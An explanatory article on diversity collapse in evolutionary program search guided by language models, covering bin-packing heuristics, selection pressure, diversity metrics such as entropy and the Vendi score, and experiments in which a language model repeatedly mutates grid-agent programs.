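# Diversity collapse in evolutionary program search guided by language models

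## How do language models evolve programs, and what is diversity collapse?

LLM-guided evolutionary program search finds computer programs by repeatedly rewriting earlier ones. The new versions are written by a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. Ordinary software, called the evaluator, runs and scores each version. The good ones join a stored population, and some of them appear in the model's later prompts. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used the method to design virtual walking robots. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, then made it widely known. FunSearch found new results in mathematics. AlphaEvolve can evolve entire codebases, whereas FunSearch evolved single functions, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

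Such searches often improve fast and then stall. One possible cause is diversity collapse, in which the population fills up with variants of a few kinds of program while clearly better kinds remain unexplored.

### One turn of the loop

Online bin packing is a convenient example because a program for it can be one line long. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one is known. The aim is to use few bins. A packing rule scores every bin with enough room, including empty bins, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. If *s* is the item's size and *b* is the space left in a bin, the score *s* − *b* gives best fit, an old hand-written rule that picks the fullest bin the item fits into. If all bins get the same score and ties go to the earliest bin, the result is first fit, which is just as old.

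*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch to this problem, with best fit as the seed program. At each turn, the system randomly draws two parents from the population, favouring high scores and short code. It puts both in a prompt, labelling the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1, then adds only the opening line of version 2. The model completes version 2, which becomes the child. The evaluator runs the child on a set of packing problems and counts the bins it uses. The system discards children that crash, run too long or return invalid output, and adds the rest to the population with their scores. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its model in this way.

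Liang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoMaestro* that current systems all share this cycle of storing programs, choosing parents, generating new programs and evaluating them. The details vary. In the open-source OpenEvolve, for instance, the model edits a single parent, and the prompt also includes three to five other stored programs, according to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026).

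A language model retains nothing between prompts (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024, *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*), so in the basic loop the population is the search's only memory. Once the last program of some kind drops out, that kind can come back only if the model happens to write it again.

FunSearch beat best fit. On the smallest of four standard benchmarks, it reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 5.81% to 5.30%, and on the largest from 4.94% to 2.47%. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) worked out what the winning rule, here called the tight-fit rule, does with items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. The rule puts an item in a bin where it would leave a gap of at most 7, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first bin where the item would leave a gap of more than 21.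 For example, an item of size 40 goes into a bin with 45 left but not into one with 55 left, because no item is small enough to fit in the remaining 15.

### Blind and informed mutation

The mutation operator turns a parent program into a changed child. In classical genetic programming, which long predates language models, the operator treats the program as a tree of operations and replaces a random node with something random, without regard to what the program does. Applied to best fit, it might turn *s* − *b* into *s* − *s*, which gives every bin a score of zero and so turns best fit into first fit. Or it might change the minus to a plus, which puts every item in its own bin.

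One-line programs can often be changed without breaking. In longer programs, changing a single expression will probably break the program, and changing several is even more likely to, as *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) notes. Improvements that need several coordinated changes are therefore very hard to reach.

Lehman and colleagues compared blind mutation with a small language model trained on code changes made by human programmers. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, planted up to five bugs in it, and gave each operator a single step to fix them all. The blind operator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The language model could still fix all five. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the blind operator was simple and the model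 could read a description of the correct function and the instruction "Fixed bugs", neither of which blind mutation can use. Still, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the model makes coordinated changes that random edits almost never produce.

Plausible code is not necessarily new, however. Hemberg and colleagues give a sample exchange in which the prompt is to rephrase the expression (*x0* × *x1*) + (1 − 0) as a new one. The model replies with (*x0* × *x1*) + 1, which is tidier but computes exactly the same thing. The word "rephrase" invites that sort of answer, but the example shows how an operator can produce new text at every step without changing what the program computes.

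### Two ways to empty a population

The first cause of lost diversity is selection pressure, which is how strongly a search favours high-scoring programs as parents. The second is the operator, if it keeps proposing the same programs. A toy population can show the effect of each separately.

A hypothetical set of ten packing rules contains four variants of best fit, three of first fit, and three rough drafts of the tight-fit rule with badly chosen thresholds. Best fit wastes 5.8% and first fit 6.4%, as on FunSearch's smallest benchmark, and we assume the drafts waste 7%.

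Suppose first that the operator is neutral, so that a child always belongs to its parent's family and scores about the same. In each round, the two best programs produce one child each, and the two worst of the resulting twelve are removed. The parents are always best-fit rules. The drafts are removed first, then the first-fit rules, and after three rounds only best-fit rules remain. The population has then lost the only family that could have reached 5.3% with better thresholds.

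Diversity can collapse even without selection. Suppose that in each round the model rewrites all ten programs and every child replaces its parent whatever its score, so no program leaves more descendants than another. If the model always rewrites a best-fit rule as another best-fit rule, and turns any other program into one half the time, the number of other programs falls on average from six to three after one round, to 1.5 after two, and to fewer than 0.1 after six.

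| Round | Selection alone (best fit / first fit / tight fit) | Operator alone, on average (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 / 3 |
| 1 | 6 / 3 / 1 | 7 / 1.5 / 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8.5 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 3 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 9.25 / 0.375 / 0.375 |

The two columns end up similar but need different fixes. Gentler selection would have kept the drafts in the first case. The second case has no selection, and adding some might even help by preserving a good tight-fit rule that the model would otherwise rewrite into best fit.

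Real systems can select about as strongly as the toy does. The search loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) takes parents only from the top fifth of the population, and once the population is full it keeps only the highest scorers. *RankEvolve* (2026) warns that always mutating the best program would quickly stall a search. In evolutionary computation, a standard measure of selection pressure is takeover time, which *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) describes as the time the best individual takes to fill the population with copies of itself when selection runs without mutation. A shorter takeover time means higher selection pressure.

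Discarding the worst candidates creates selection pressure even when every candidate is equally likely to become a parent. Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, proved this for a search over strings of zeros and ones with two equally good solutions, all ones and all zeros. Every string had the same chance of becoming a parent, and the search removed the worst string after each new child. With high probability, such a search fails to find both solutions in any reasonable time, however large the population (within polynomial bounds), because descendants of strings on one solution's side soon take over. The theorem concerns random bit flips, so it does not apply directly to a model that rewrites code, but it shows that weak selection can be enough for a takeover.

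Evidence from language models also suggests that ideas with strong first versions crowd out ideas with weak ones. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, followed searches for fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. When the first kernel built on a new idea was faster than the best so far, the search produced dozens more of that type. When it was slower, the search produced only a handful more, and when it was much slower, often none. The first kernel to use the human experts' approach was almost always slower than the best so far. Ran and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since a weak first version may also signal an idea that the model cannot implement well.

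The cleanest way to isolate the operator's effect is to run it without selection, as in the second toy case. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate programs repeatedly and accepted every valid result. Most runs returned to a few structures, while blind mutation under the same conditions did not. In an ordinary search, the effects of the operator and selection are harder to separate because selection also determines which programs the model reads next.

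### When narrowing does no harm

Whether a population has narrowed depends on what counts as a different kind of program. Two programs with different text can share a skeleton, the control structure left after blanking out the specific actions and values. Programs with different skeletons can also share a design principle, the idea behind a whole family of programs.

Bin packing offers a real example of the latter. Herrmann and Pallez studied three evolved rules, two from FunSearch and one from a rival system called Evolution of Heuristics. The first is a series of if-statements. The second is a formula with squares and cubes that subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score, and the third is built on exponentials and square roots. All three rely on the tight-fit principle, though establishing this for the second took several rounds of experiments. Herrmann and Pallez then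 wrote the principle as a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds, it beat FunSearch's two rules by 0.71% and 0.12% on average, each on the kind of problem that rule had evolved for.

Ran and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. The chance that a search with history *H* produces candidate *x* next is

*q*(*x* | *H*) = Σ *q*(*x* | *p*, *H*) · *P*(*p* | *H*),

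where the sum runs over all principles *p*. Collapse at the level of principles means that the weights *P*(*p* | *H*) have piled up on a few principles and stopped moving. The first factor can stay as lively as ever, so that new candidates keep coming, all of them built on the same old ideas.

If the few remaining kinds of program are already about as good as any known, the population has undergone benign convergence, which is what a successful search should do. Ran and colleagues therefore report strong support for collapse only when a run meets three conditions. For kernels, the best program must take at least twice as long to run as an expert's, the ten fastest kernels must include no more than two kinds (by a count that gives rare kinds little weight), and progress must have nearly stopped with at least 30% of the budget left. Of 80 runs on four kernel tasks, 48 met all three conditions.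 On a fifth task, a routine called RMSNorm, 24 of 25 runs were just as narrow, but all 25 produced kernels that ran in less than half the expert's time.

Diversity alone can't distinguish the RMSNorm runs from the failed ones, so they have to be compared with the expert's kernel, which is outside the population. This comparison is imperfect. A run may beat the expert's kernel and still miss a better one, or fall short because it implemented the right idea badly. For a truly open problem, there may be no good reference to compare against.

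Whether the bin-packing rules' convergence on tight fit did harm depends on the benchmark. On a second type of problem, with item sizes drawn from a bell-shaped Weibull distribution, FunSearch's rule came within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum number of bins when there were 100,000 items. No unexplored kind of rule could be clearly better there, so the convergence did no harm. On the four standard benchmarks, a gap of 2.5% to 5.3% remained. It is unclear how much of that gap an online rule could close, because the minimum assumes that all the items are known in advance.

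The judgment that a collapse is benign also applies only to the problems the evaluator uses. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested ten packing rules on 6,064 problems from twelve other collections. FunSearch's Weibull rule wasted the most space on every collection, and plain best fit did best overall.

### Controls on diversity

One of several ways to limit diversity collapse is to divide the population into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately and only occasionally receive programs from one another. This keeps an early winner from taking over the whole population at once. In *MadEvolve* (2026), a system for evolving trading strategies, each island periodically passes some of its best programs to its neighbour in a ring.

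An archive is the store of past programs from which the system draws parents and examples. A MAP-Elites archive has a cell for each combination of chosen features, such as code length, and keeps the best program found for each cell. A tight-fit draft at 7% would stay in the archive as long as no better program fell into the same cell.

Prompt sampling selects which earlier programs go into the model's prompt. These include the parent, which the model edits, and sometimes inspiration programs, which it can draw on without editing.

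Raising the sampling temperature makes the model choose each next token, a word or fragment of a word, more randomly, so it acts on the operator directly. Selection temperature is a separate setting that affects the choice of parents, and raising it gives lower-scoring programs a better chance of being chosen.

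## How can you tell whether a population of programs is diverse?

Diversity can be measured at four levels: the programs' exact text, their skeletons, their behaviour on test inputs and their design principles.

A population of ten packing programs can have ten different texts but only three skeletons, two behaviours and two design principles. In one example, nine of the programs are best fit. Six of these are one-line formulas such as *s* − *b* and 2(*s* − *b*), some with different variable names. The other three first check whether the item would fill the bin exactly, but this extra if-statement never changes a decision. The tenth program is a tight-fit rule with two if-statements, one per threshold.

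### Effective numbers

A plain count gives a family with one member the same weight as a family with nine. The effective number takes the shares into account. If family *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the population, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

and the effective number is exp(*H*). For the two families in the example, *H* = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the effective number is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. Ten different texts amount to little more than one family.

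Ecologists use the same formula for species. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) explains that a population spread evenly over *n* species gets the value *n*, and a population with only one species gets 1. In the toy population where selection alone eliminated first fit and tight fit, the effective number of families falls from 3.0 to 2.5, then 1.6, and finally 1.

The formula works at any level once someone has sorted the programs into kinds. For instance, the skeletons of the ten programs fall into groups of six, three and one, which gives an effective number of 2.5. The result depends only on the shares, so it would be the same if the tenth program were useless or the two families were closely related.

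### Text and skeletons

The simplest measure of diversity in the programs' text is the number of exact duplicates. Edit distance, a finer measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one program into another. It is often divided by the length of the longer program so that it lies between 0 and 1. Gurkan and colleagues count edits in tokens, so a long variable name counts no more than a short one.

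Renaming still inflates the distance. Changing *s* − *b* to *size* − *space* replaces two of the three tokens, a distance of 0.67, but the rule packs items as before. The distance is only 0.33 if *s* − *b* becomes *s* + *b*, which replaces one token, even though the rule then puts every item in its own bin. *Learning Blended, Precise Semantic Program Embeddings* (Wang and Su, 2019) gives a similar example with sorting programs, in which the text of two versions of bubble sort is less alike than the text of one of them and a program that does something else.

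Another text measure compares the sets of five-token sequences, *A* and *B*, that occur in two programs. Their Jaccard distance is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. In the kernel searches of Ran and colleagues, this distance still averaged 0.55 to 0.72 at the end for three of four models, while the effective number of computational approaches was between 1.03 and 1.14.

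Skeletons remove much of this surface variety. Gurkan and colleagues study programs that steer an agent around a grid. To get a program's skeleton, they replace every action with ACTION, every direction with DIR and every sensor check with PRED, and they merge "and", "or" and "not" into BOOL. They keep the branches, loops and sequences, so "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" becomes "if PRED(DIR), ACTION, otherwise ACTION". The number of distinct skeletons measures structural variety.

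Comparing skeletons can understate or overstate diversity. An agent that turns away from walls and an agent that walks into them may have the same skeleton. And the superfluous if-statement in three of the best-fit programs gives them a different skeleton from programs that follow the same rule without it.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use a measure that keeps more detail. They parse each program into a syntax tree, give all variables standard names, and extract every subtree of height four. The score for a pair of programs is the number of distinct subtrees divided by the total number in both. Renaming variables doesn't affect the score, but a loop rewritten as a recursion still counts as different, and a program that doesn't parse gets no score.

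### Behaviour on test inputs

Running the programs avoids the problem of surface form. Shypula and colleagues define the behaviour of a program *g* as the list of its outputs on fixed test inputs,

*S*(*g*) = (*g*(*t*₁), *g*(*t*₂), …, *g*(*t*_L)),

and call two programs equivalent if the lists match. A program is valid if it returns an output on every test without an error. The simplest score is the number of distinct behaviours among the valid programs, divided by the number *K* of all programs.

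Larger samples lower this score. If the ten packing programs became a hundred in the same proportions, the distinct share would fall from 2/10 to 2/100, although the mix is unchanged. Shypula and colleagues therefore also average over all pairs:

*D* = 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) · Σ *d*(*g*ⱼ, *g*ₖ), summed over pairs with *j* < *k*.

Here *d* is 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and behave the same. Otherwise it is 1. For the ten programs, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so *D* is 0.20. For a hundred programs, it is 0.18. Oddly, a valid program and an invalid one count as a diverse pair.

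Friedman and Dieng point out that pairwise averages have a weakness too, because they level off as variety grows. In a large population with two equally common kinds of program, half of all pairs differ. With four kinds, three quarters differ, and with eight, seven eighths do, although the effective number of kinds doubles each time.

Comparing programs by their score signatures, the lists of their scores on the separate test problems, takes less work than comparing their full outputs. Suppose bins hold 10 and items of size 5, 6 and 4 arrive. First fit puts the last item in the first bin, and best fit puts it in the second, which it fills exactly. Both use two bins, so their signatures agree even though their outputs differ. If another item of size 5 follows, first fit needs a third bin and best fit doesn't. Whether signatures can tell two programs apart therefore depends on the test problems.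 Full outputs have the same limitation to a lesser degree, since two programs may differ only on an input that nobody tested.

Behaviour can also be too fine a measure of diversity. A tight-fit rule with thresholds of 7 and 21 will eventually pack some item differently from one with thresholds of 6 and 20, even though both use the same idea. And when a task has only one correct output, behaviour in this sense can't distinguish one correct program from another. For example, every correct sorting program returns the same sorted list, whatever its algorithm.

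### Design principles

Design principles have to be recognised before they can be counted, usually by a person or a language model with a list of categories. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had a model label human solutions to programming-contest problems using 13 broad paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. The effective number of labels then measures diversity at any of these three levels.

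Labels are only as reliable as the categories and the judge. For each of 7,623 problems, Jangra and Muresan kept a pair of solutions that language-model judges had classified as algorithmically different. In 675 of those pairs, about 9%, the two solutions received identical labels at all three levels. Either the judges were wrong about the difference or the categories were too coarse to capture it. A fixed list of categories is also a drawback in a search for new ideas, because a new principle has no category yet and may be put under an old one.

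Recognising a principle can also take several rounds of experiments, as it did for one of FunSearch's packing formulas, so doing this for thousands of candidates is impractical.

### Embeddings

An embedding model is a substitute that needs little computation. It turns a program into a vector (a list of numbers) and ideally gives similar programs similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

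Embedding models differ in which programs they place close together. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 of them through two retrieval tests. In the first, a program's ten nearest neighbours had to include a solution to the same problem in another programming language. In the second, they had to include a program by the same author. CodeR passed the first test 99.6% of the time and the second 48.1%, while Llama-Embed-8B passed the first 14.2% of the time and the second 97.3%. Across all 14 models, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.93.

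Neither kind of model is an obvious choice for program search, where all candidates address the same problem. The first kind may place them all close together, and the second may separate them by naming and layout. When Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict algorithm tags such as "dynamic programming" from the vectors, the best embedding model reached an accuracy score (F1) of only 0.54 out of 1. They also rewrote programs without changing their behavior, for example by turning a for-loop into a while-loop. In every model, bigger rewrites moved the vector further, so a diversity measure based on embeddings partly reflects rewording.

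Broken code can also look diverse. Shypula and colleagues measured embedding distances among programs from three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Programs from the version without fine-tuning were the most diverse by this measure, although very few of them ran.

Jangra and Muresan checked embeddings against six language-model judges on 100 pairs of solutions. They measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random pair of different solutions as less alike than a random pair of similar ones. The embedding model scored 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5, and the judges agreed with one another at about 0.85. An embedding of that quality can show a broad trend but is unreliable for deciding whether two particular programs share an algorithm.

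### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, extends the effective number to programs that nobody has sorted into kinds. It starts from a table *K* of similarities between all pairs of *n* programs, with 1 for each program's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of *K*/*n* describe how the population spreads over independent directions of variation. For a suitable similarity function they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of families:

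Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If programs have similarity 1 within a family and 0 across families, the ten packing programs give eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros. The score is exp(0.325), or 1.4, as before. If best fit and tight fit instead have similarity 0.5, the score drops to 1.3. Unlike the plain effective number, the score reflects how different the families are.

Faults in the similarity function also distort the Vendi score. Suppose an embedding gives any two different texts a similarity of 0.8, whatever their families. The ten programs then have a Vendi score of 2.4, and would have the same score if all ten were differently worded versions of best fit. A hundred such programs would score 4.1, because many small differences in wording add up. Jangra and Muresan therefore match sample sizes when they compare sources of programs.

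The same effect makes it risky to read the score as a count of distinct algorithms. Jangra and Muresan's test set has about 26 human solutions per problem, with an average Vendi score of 14.3, but 26 solutions to a typical contest problem are unlikely to include fourteen distinct algorithms. Comparing the scores of two equal-sized sets is more reliable than interpreting a single score.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that computing the score from a full similarity table takes time that grows with the cube of the number of programs. Friedman and Dieng show that with short embedding vectors, the time grows only in proportion to the number of programs. The score needs no labels, so it suits systems such as *VendiEvolve* that monitor for collapse during a search.

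### Two indices and three systems

In *HSEvo*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, Pham, Doan and Huynh (2024) measured the diversity of populations of evolved programs with two entropy-based indices. They compared FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a description of each idea along with its code, and ReEvo, in which a language model compares earlier programs and writes advice for later prompts. They then built a fourth system, also called HSEvo.

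For both indices, Pham and colleagues strip out comments, put the code into a standard layout and compute a vector for each program with an embedding model called CodeT5+. They add every program the run generates to an archive, so the indices describe what the run has produced so far. The current population of ten can be uniform while the archive is still varied.

The Shannon–Wiener diversity index (SWDI) is calculated from clusters of similar programs in the archive. A program joins a cluster if its cosine similarity to every member is at least 0.95, and otherwise it starts a new one. The index is the entropy of the clusters' shares of the archive, so exp(SWDI) is an effective number of clusters. For example, an SWDI of 3.0 corresponds to about 20 equally common clusters. The index depends a good deal on the similarity threshold, since a stricter one splits the same programs into more clusters.

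The cumulative diversity index (CDI) is computed without clusters, from the shortest network of links that connects all programs in the archive (a minimum spanning tree). If *d*ᵢ is the length of link *i*, the CDI is the entropy of the links' shares of the total length, *p*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ / Σ *d*ⱼ.

The CDI formula measures how even the links are, although Pham and colleagues interpret a high CDI as a widely spread population. Suppose eight links of length 0.01 connect the nine best-fit programs, and a link of length 1 connects them to the tight-fit rule. The CDI is 0.42. Replacing the tight-fit rule with a tenth best-fit program, another 0.01 away, removes the only other family from the population but raises the CDI fivefold, to ln 9, or 2.2.

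The CDI also grows with the size of the archive. With *N* programs it cannot exceed ln(*N* − 1), so a run with 200 programs can reach at most 5.3. Pham and colleagues deliberately kept this effect because they consider the number of candidates part of diversity. But they gave each system the same budget of 425,000 tokens, so a system that uses fewer tokens per program can get a higher CDI without exploring more ideas.

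The tests covered three problems. The first was online bin packing with 5,000 items per instance. In the second, the travelling salesman problem, the evolved program guides a conventional solver towards a short tour of 100 cities. In the third, the orienteering problem, it guides a solver that collects as many points as possible on a route of limited length. Each system had three runs per problem. Lower scores are better on all three problems, and the figures after ± are the reported spreads.

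| System | Bin packing: CDI; score | Travelling salesman: CDI; score | Orienteering: CDI; score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 4.97; 2.05 ± 2.01 | 5.24; 0.09 ± 0.06 | not run |
| EoH | 5.86; 3.17 ± 2.97 | 5.81; 1.09 ± 3.11 | 6.17; −14.62 ± 0.22 |
| ReEvo | 4.91; 2.48 ± 3.74 | 5.15; 0.05 ± 0.06 | 5.02; −14.54 ± 0.21 |
| HSEvo | 5.68; 1.07 ± 1.11 | 5.41; 0.02 ± 0.03 | 5.67; −14.62 ± 0.12 |

EoH had the highest CDI on every problem and the worst average score on two of the three. Pham and colleagues conclude that it explores too much and refines too little, and they call its scores unstable. Its scores were unstable on the travelling salesman problem, where their spread was about fifty times as large as that of FunSearch or ReEvo. On bin packing, however, ReEvo had a larger spread than EoH, even though its diversity was low.

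Even the travelling salesman result may depend on a single run. The score is the gap to the optimal tour, which cannot be negative, so three runs averaging 1.09 cannot have a standard deviation of 3.11. If 3.11 is instead the difference between the best and worst runs, one run failed badly and the other two were about as good as FunSearch's.

On orienteering, high diversity was associated with slightly better scores, but the difference between EoH and ReEvo is smaller than either method's spread. On bin packing, the differences among FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo are also within the spreads.

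Pham and colleagues also followed the indices during three ReEvo runs on bin packing. In two runs, the SWDI rose while the score was flat, and the researchers link this wider exploration to later improvements. In the third, the SWDI fell and the score stayed flat for longer. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only three runs.

HSEvo was meant to combine diversity with refinement. It picks parents at random, asks the language model to play different experts, such as Albert Einstein, when writing the first programs, and tunes the best program's numerical settings with harmony search, a conventional optimisation method. It had the best average score on two problems and tied with EoH on the third. But it differs from the other systems in several ways at once, so its scores can't be credited to diversity. Adding only harmony search to ReEvo moved the orienteering score from −14.54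 to −14.58 (lower is better), well within the spread. With a smaller budget of 150,000 tokens, ReEvo with HSEvo's way of writing advice scored −14.36, better than HSEvo's −14.07, although HSEvo had the higher CDI. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) cites HSEvo as evidence that keeping varied candidates is valuable, but these results don't support that conclusion.

The ranking of the systems is dated, because all runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. A stronger model might change both how varied the programs are and how well each system refines them. ReEvo's tendency to narrow, however, has also appeared in newer work on molecule design, where Ran and colleagues found an effective number of only 2.7 core structures among its 50 best candidates.

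## Does a language model left to mutate on its own keep finding new programs?

A language model left to mutate programs on its own usually stops finding new ones before long. In the most thorough test so far, by Gurkan and colleagues, most chains of mutations soon began returning to programs they had already visited, and these programs shared an even smaller number of skeletons. A few of the instructions and at least one model, however, kept producing new programs to the end.

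### Three hundred mutations without selection

To isolate the mutation operator, meaning the model together with its prompt, Gurkan and colleagues removed selection. Each child becomes the next parent whether it is better or worse, and the chain ends after 300 steps. If the programs become less varied along the chain, the operator must be the cause.

The grid-agent programs are written in a small programming language based on Lisp, in which each command is a name followed by its arguments in brackets. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It can also check for a wall, a hazard, a resource or an empty cell, ahead or to one side. Programs combine these actions and checks with "if", "while" and a command for doing two things in a row.

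Each prompt contains the rules of the language, the current program and a one-line instruction such as "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." Software then checks that the reply is a valid program. If it isn't, the model gets up to five more tries before a backup model takes over.

The largest experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. ChatGPT wrote 50 versions of the instruction, and the researchers tried each on three starting programs, the smallest of which is just the command to move forward. This produced 150 chains, which they compared with another 150 that used classical blind mutation from the same starting programs. They limited the blindly mutated programs to a depth of four levels so that blind mutation couldn't score well just by making the code longer.

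A blind chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. By comparison, 71% of the language model's chains visited fewer than 100 different programs, and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Under most instructions, the number of different programs levelled off after 50 to 100 steps.

The programming language allows many different programs even when their structure stays the same. The middle-sized starting program has five sensor checks, six actions and one "and". Each check combines one of four sensors with one of three directions, each action has four options, and the "and" has two, so there are 12⁵ × 4⁶ × 2, or about two billion, programs with this structure. One chain kept this structure throughout and visited only 33 programs.

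A low skeleton count is weaker evidence of convergence than a low program count, because many of the instructions ask for small changes. An operator that swapped one randomly chosen sensor, direction, action or "and" at each step would never leave the skeleton either. Small changes alone don't explain a count of only 33 programs, though, because this random operator would have 44 possible swaps at each step, so it would seldom undo one and would visit more than 280 different programs in 300 steps.

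Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect of the starting program's size as modest. That is true for skeletons, since the median chain visited 7 from the smallest start and 9 from the largest. But the median number of programs rose from 37 to 150. Of the 44 chains that reached 100 programs, 35 began from the largest start, presumably because a long program has more places to make a small change. With longer starting programs, far fewer than 71% of the chains would have stayed below 100 programs.

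### Two-cycles and self-loops

Suppose program A is "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward", and program B is the same except that the agent turns right. A chain might run

A → B → A → B → A → …

The chain alternates between programs A and B, forming a two-cycle. Because A and B share a skeleton, every step returns to the same skeleton, which is a self-loop at the skeleton level. After 300 steps, the chain has visited two programs and one skeleton.

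One real chain came close to this. It wandered for a while, then alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps. To see how common such loops are, Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the instructions 30 times each and recorded every cycle. For programs, the cycles averaged between 3.4 and 5.6 steps. For skeletons, they averaged 1.04 and 1.10 steps under two of the instructions, so nearly all of those cycles were self-loops.

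An attractor is a state or group of states that a repeated process tends to fall into and stay in. These chains could escape their attractors. Some stayed with nearly identical programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different program, and then got stuck again. This would happen if the model usually, but not always, returned to the same programs. For example, if each step has a 2% chance of leaving a cycle between two programs, the chain stays in it for 50 steps on average.

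Two-cycles also appear when models rewrite ordinary prose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. Their measure of this is

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂),

where *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i* and *d* is the scaled edit distance. A perfect two-cycle has a τ of 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A single paraphrase typically differs from its source by about 0.68, so even Llama's score means that texts two rounds apart were unusually alike. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models.

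Wang and colleagues argue that the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible. The previous text is always a valid paraphrase of the current one, and after a few rounds the model also assigns it a very high probability. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth.

The same explanation fits program mutation, since undoing a small change is itself a small change. The prompt contains only the current program, so the model has no record that the previous one was A. Blind mutation has no memory either, but so many changes are possible that it rarely reverses the last one. Adding some memory may not prevent cycles. When Wang and colleagues included the previous paraphrase in the prompt and required a text different from both that and the current one, the models settled into cycles of three texts.

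The paraphrasing chains did involve some selection, though. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycles. Gurkan and colleagues accepted every valid program, so their chains show the effect of the mutation operator itself more clearly.

### How much the instruction matters

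The 30 repeated runs of the four instructions all began from the middle-sized program. On average, the chains visited these numbers of programs and skeletons:

| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
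| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as blind mutation. With the last, most chains never left a single skeleton.

Gurkan and colleagues find the effect of wording hard to predict, because similarly worded instructions can have very different results. The next table compares three pairs of similar instructions from the 50. Each cell gives three figures, for the small, middle-sized and large starts, and each figure comes from one chain.

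| What the instruction asks for | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "minor modifications" | 4 / 11 / 224 | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 41 / 50 / 119 | 10 / 7 / 4 |
| "a change to the existing structure" | 28 / 26 / 227 | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| "structural changes" | 124 / 135 / 133 | 47 / 55 / 48 |
| "exploratory alterations" | 125 / 93 / 112 | 39 / 23 / 37 |
| "exploratory modifications" | 249 / 162 / 278 | 142 / 86 / 168 |

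The researchers use the words "but meaningful" as one of their examples because these words raise the number of programs from 4 to 41 when the search begins from the small start. From the large start, however, the same words cut the number from 224 to 119. The small start is an extreme case because it is a single command and the rules allow only three programs of that length, so a model that makes only minor changes soon runs out of them.

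The other two pairs show more reliable differences. From every starting point, "structural changes" led to at least 47 skeletons, while "a change to the existing structure" led to at most 7. "Exploratory modifications" led to roughly four times as many skeletons as "exploratory alterations", a difference that would be hard to predict from the wording.

An instruction's broad effect is easier to guess. Only five of the 50 instructions led to 20 or more skeletons from all three starts. Four of these ask for "creative" or "exploratory" changes, which no other instruction on the list does, and the fifth asks for "structural changes".

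The results of single chains also depend partly on chance. From the middle-sized start, the instruction "exploratory modifications" led to 86 skeletons in the table above but averaged 140 over 30 runs, so small differences between two of the 50 instructions mean little.

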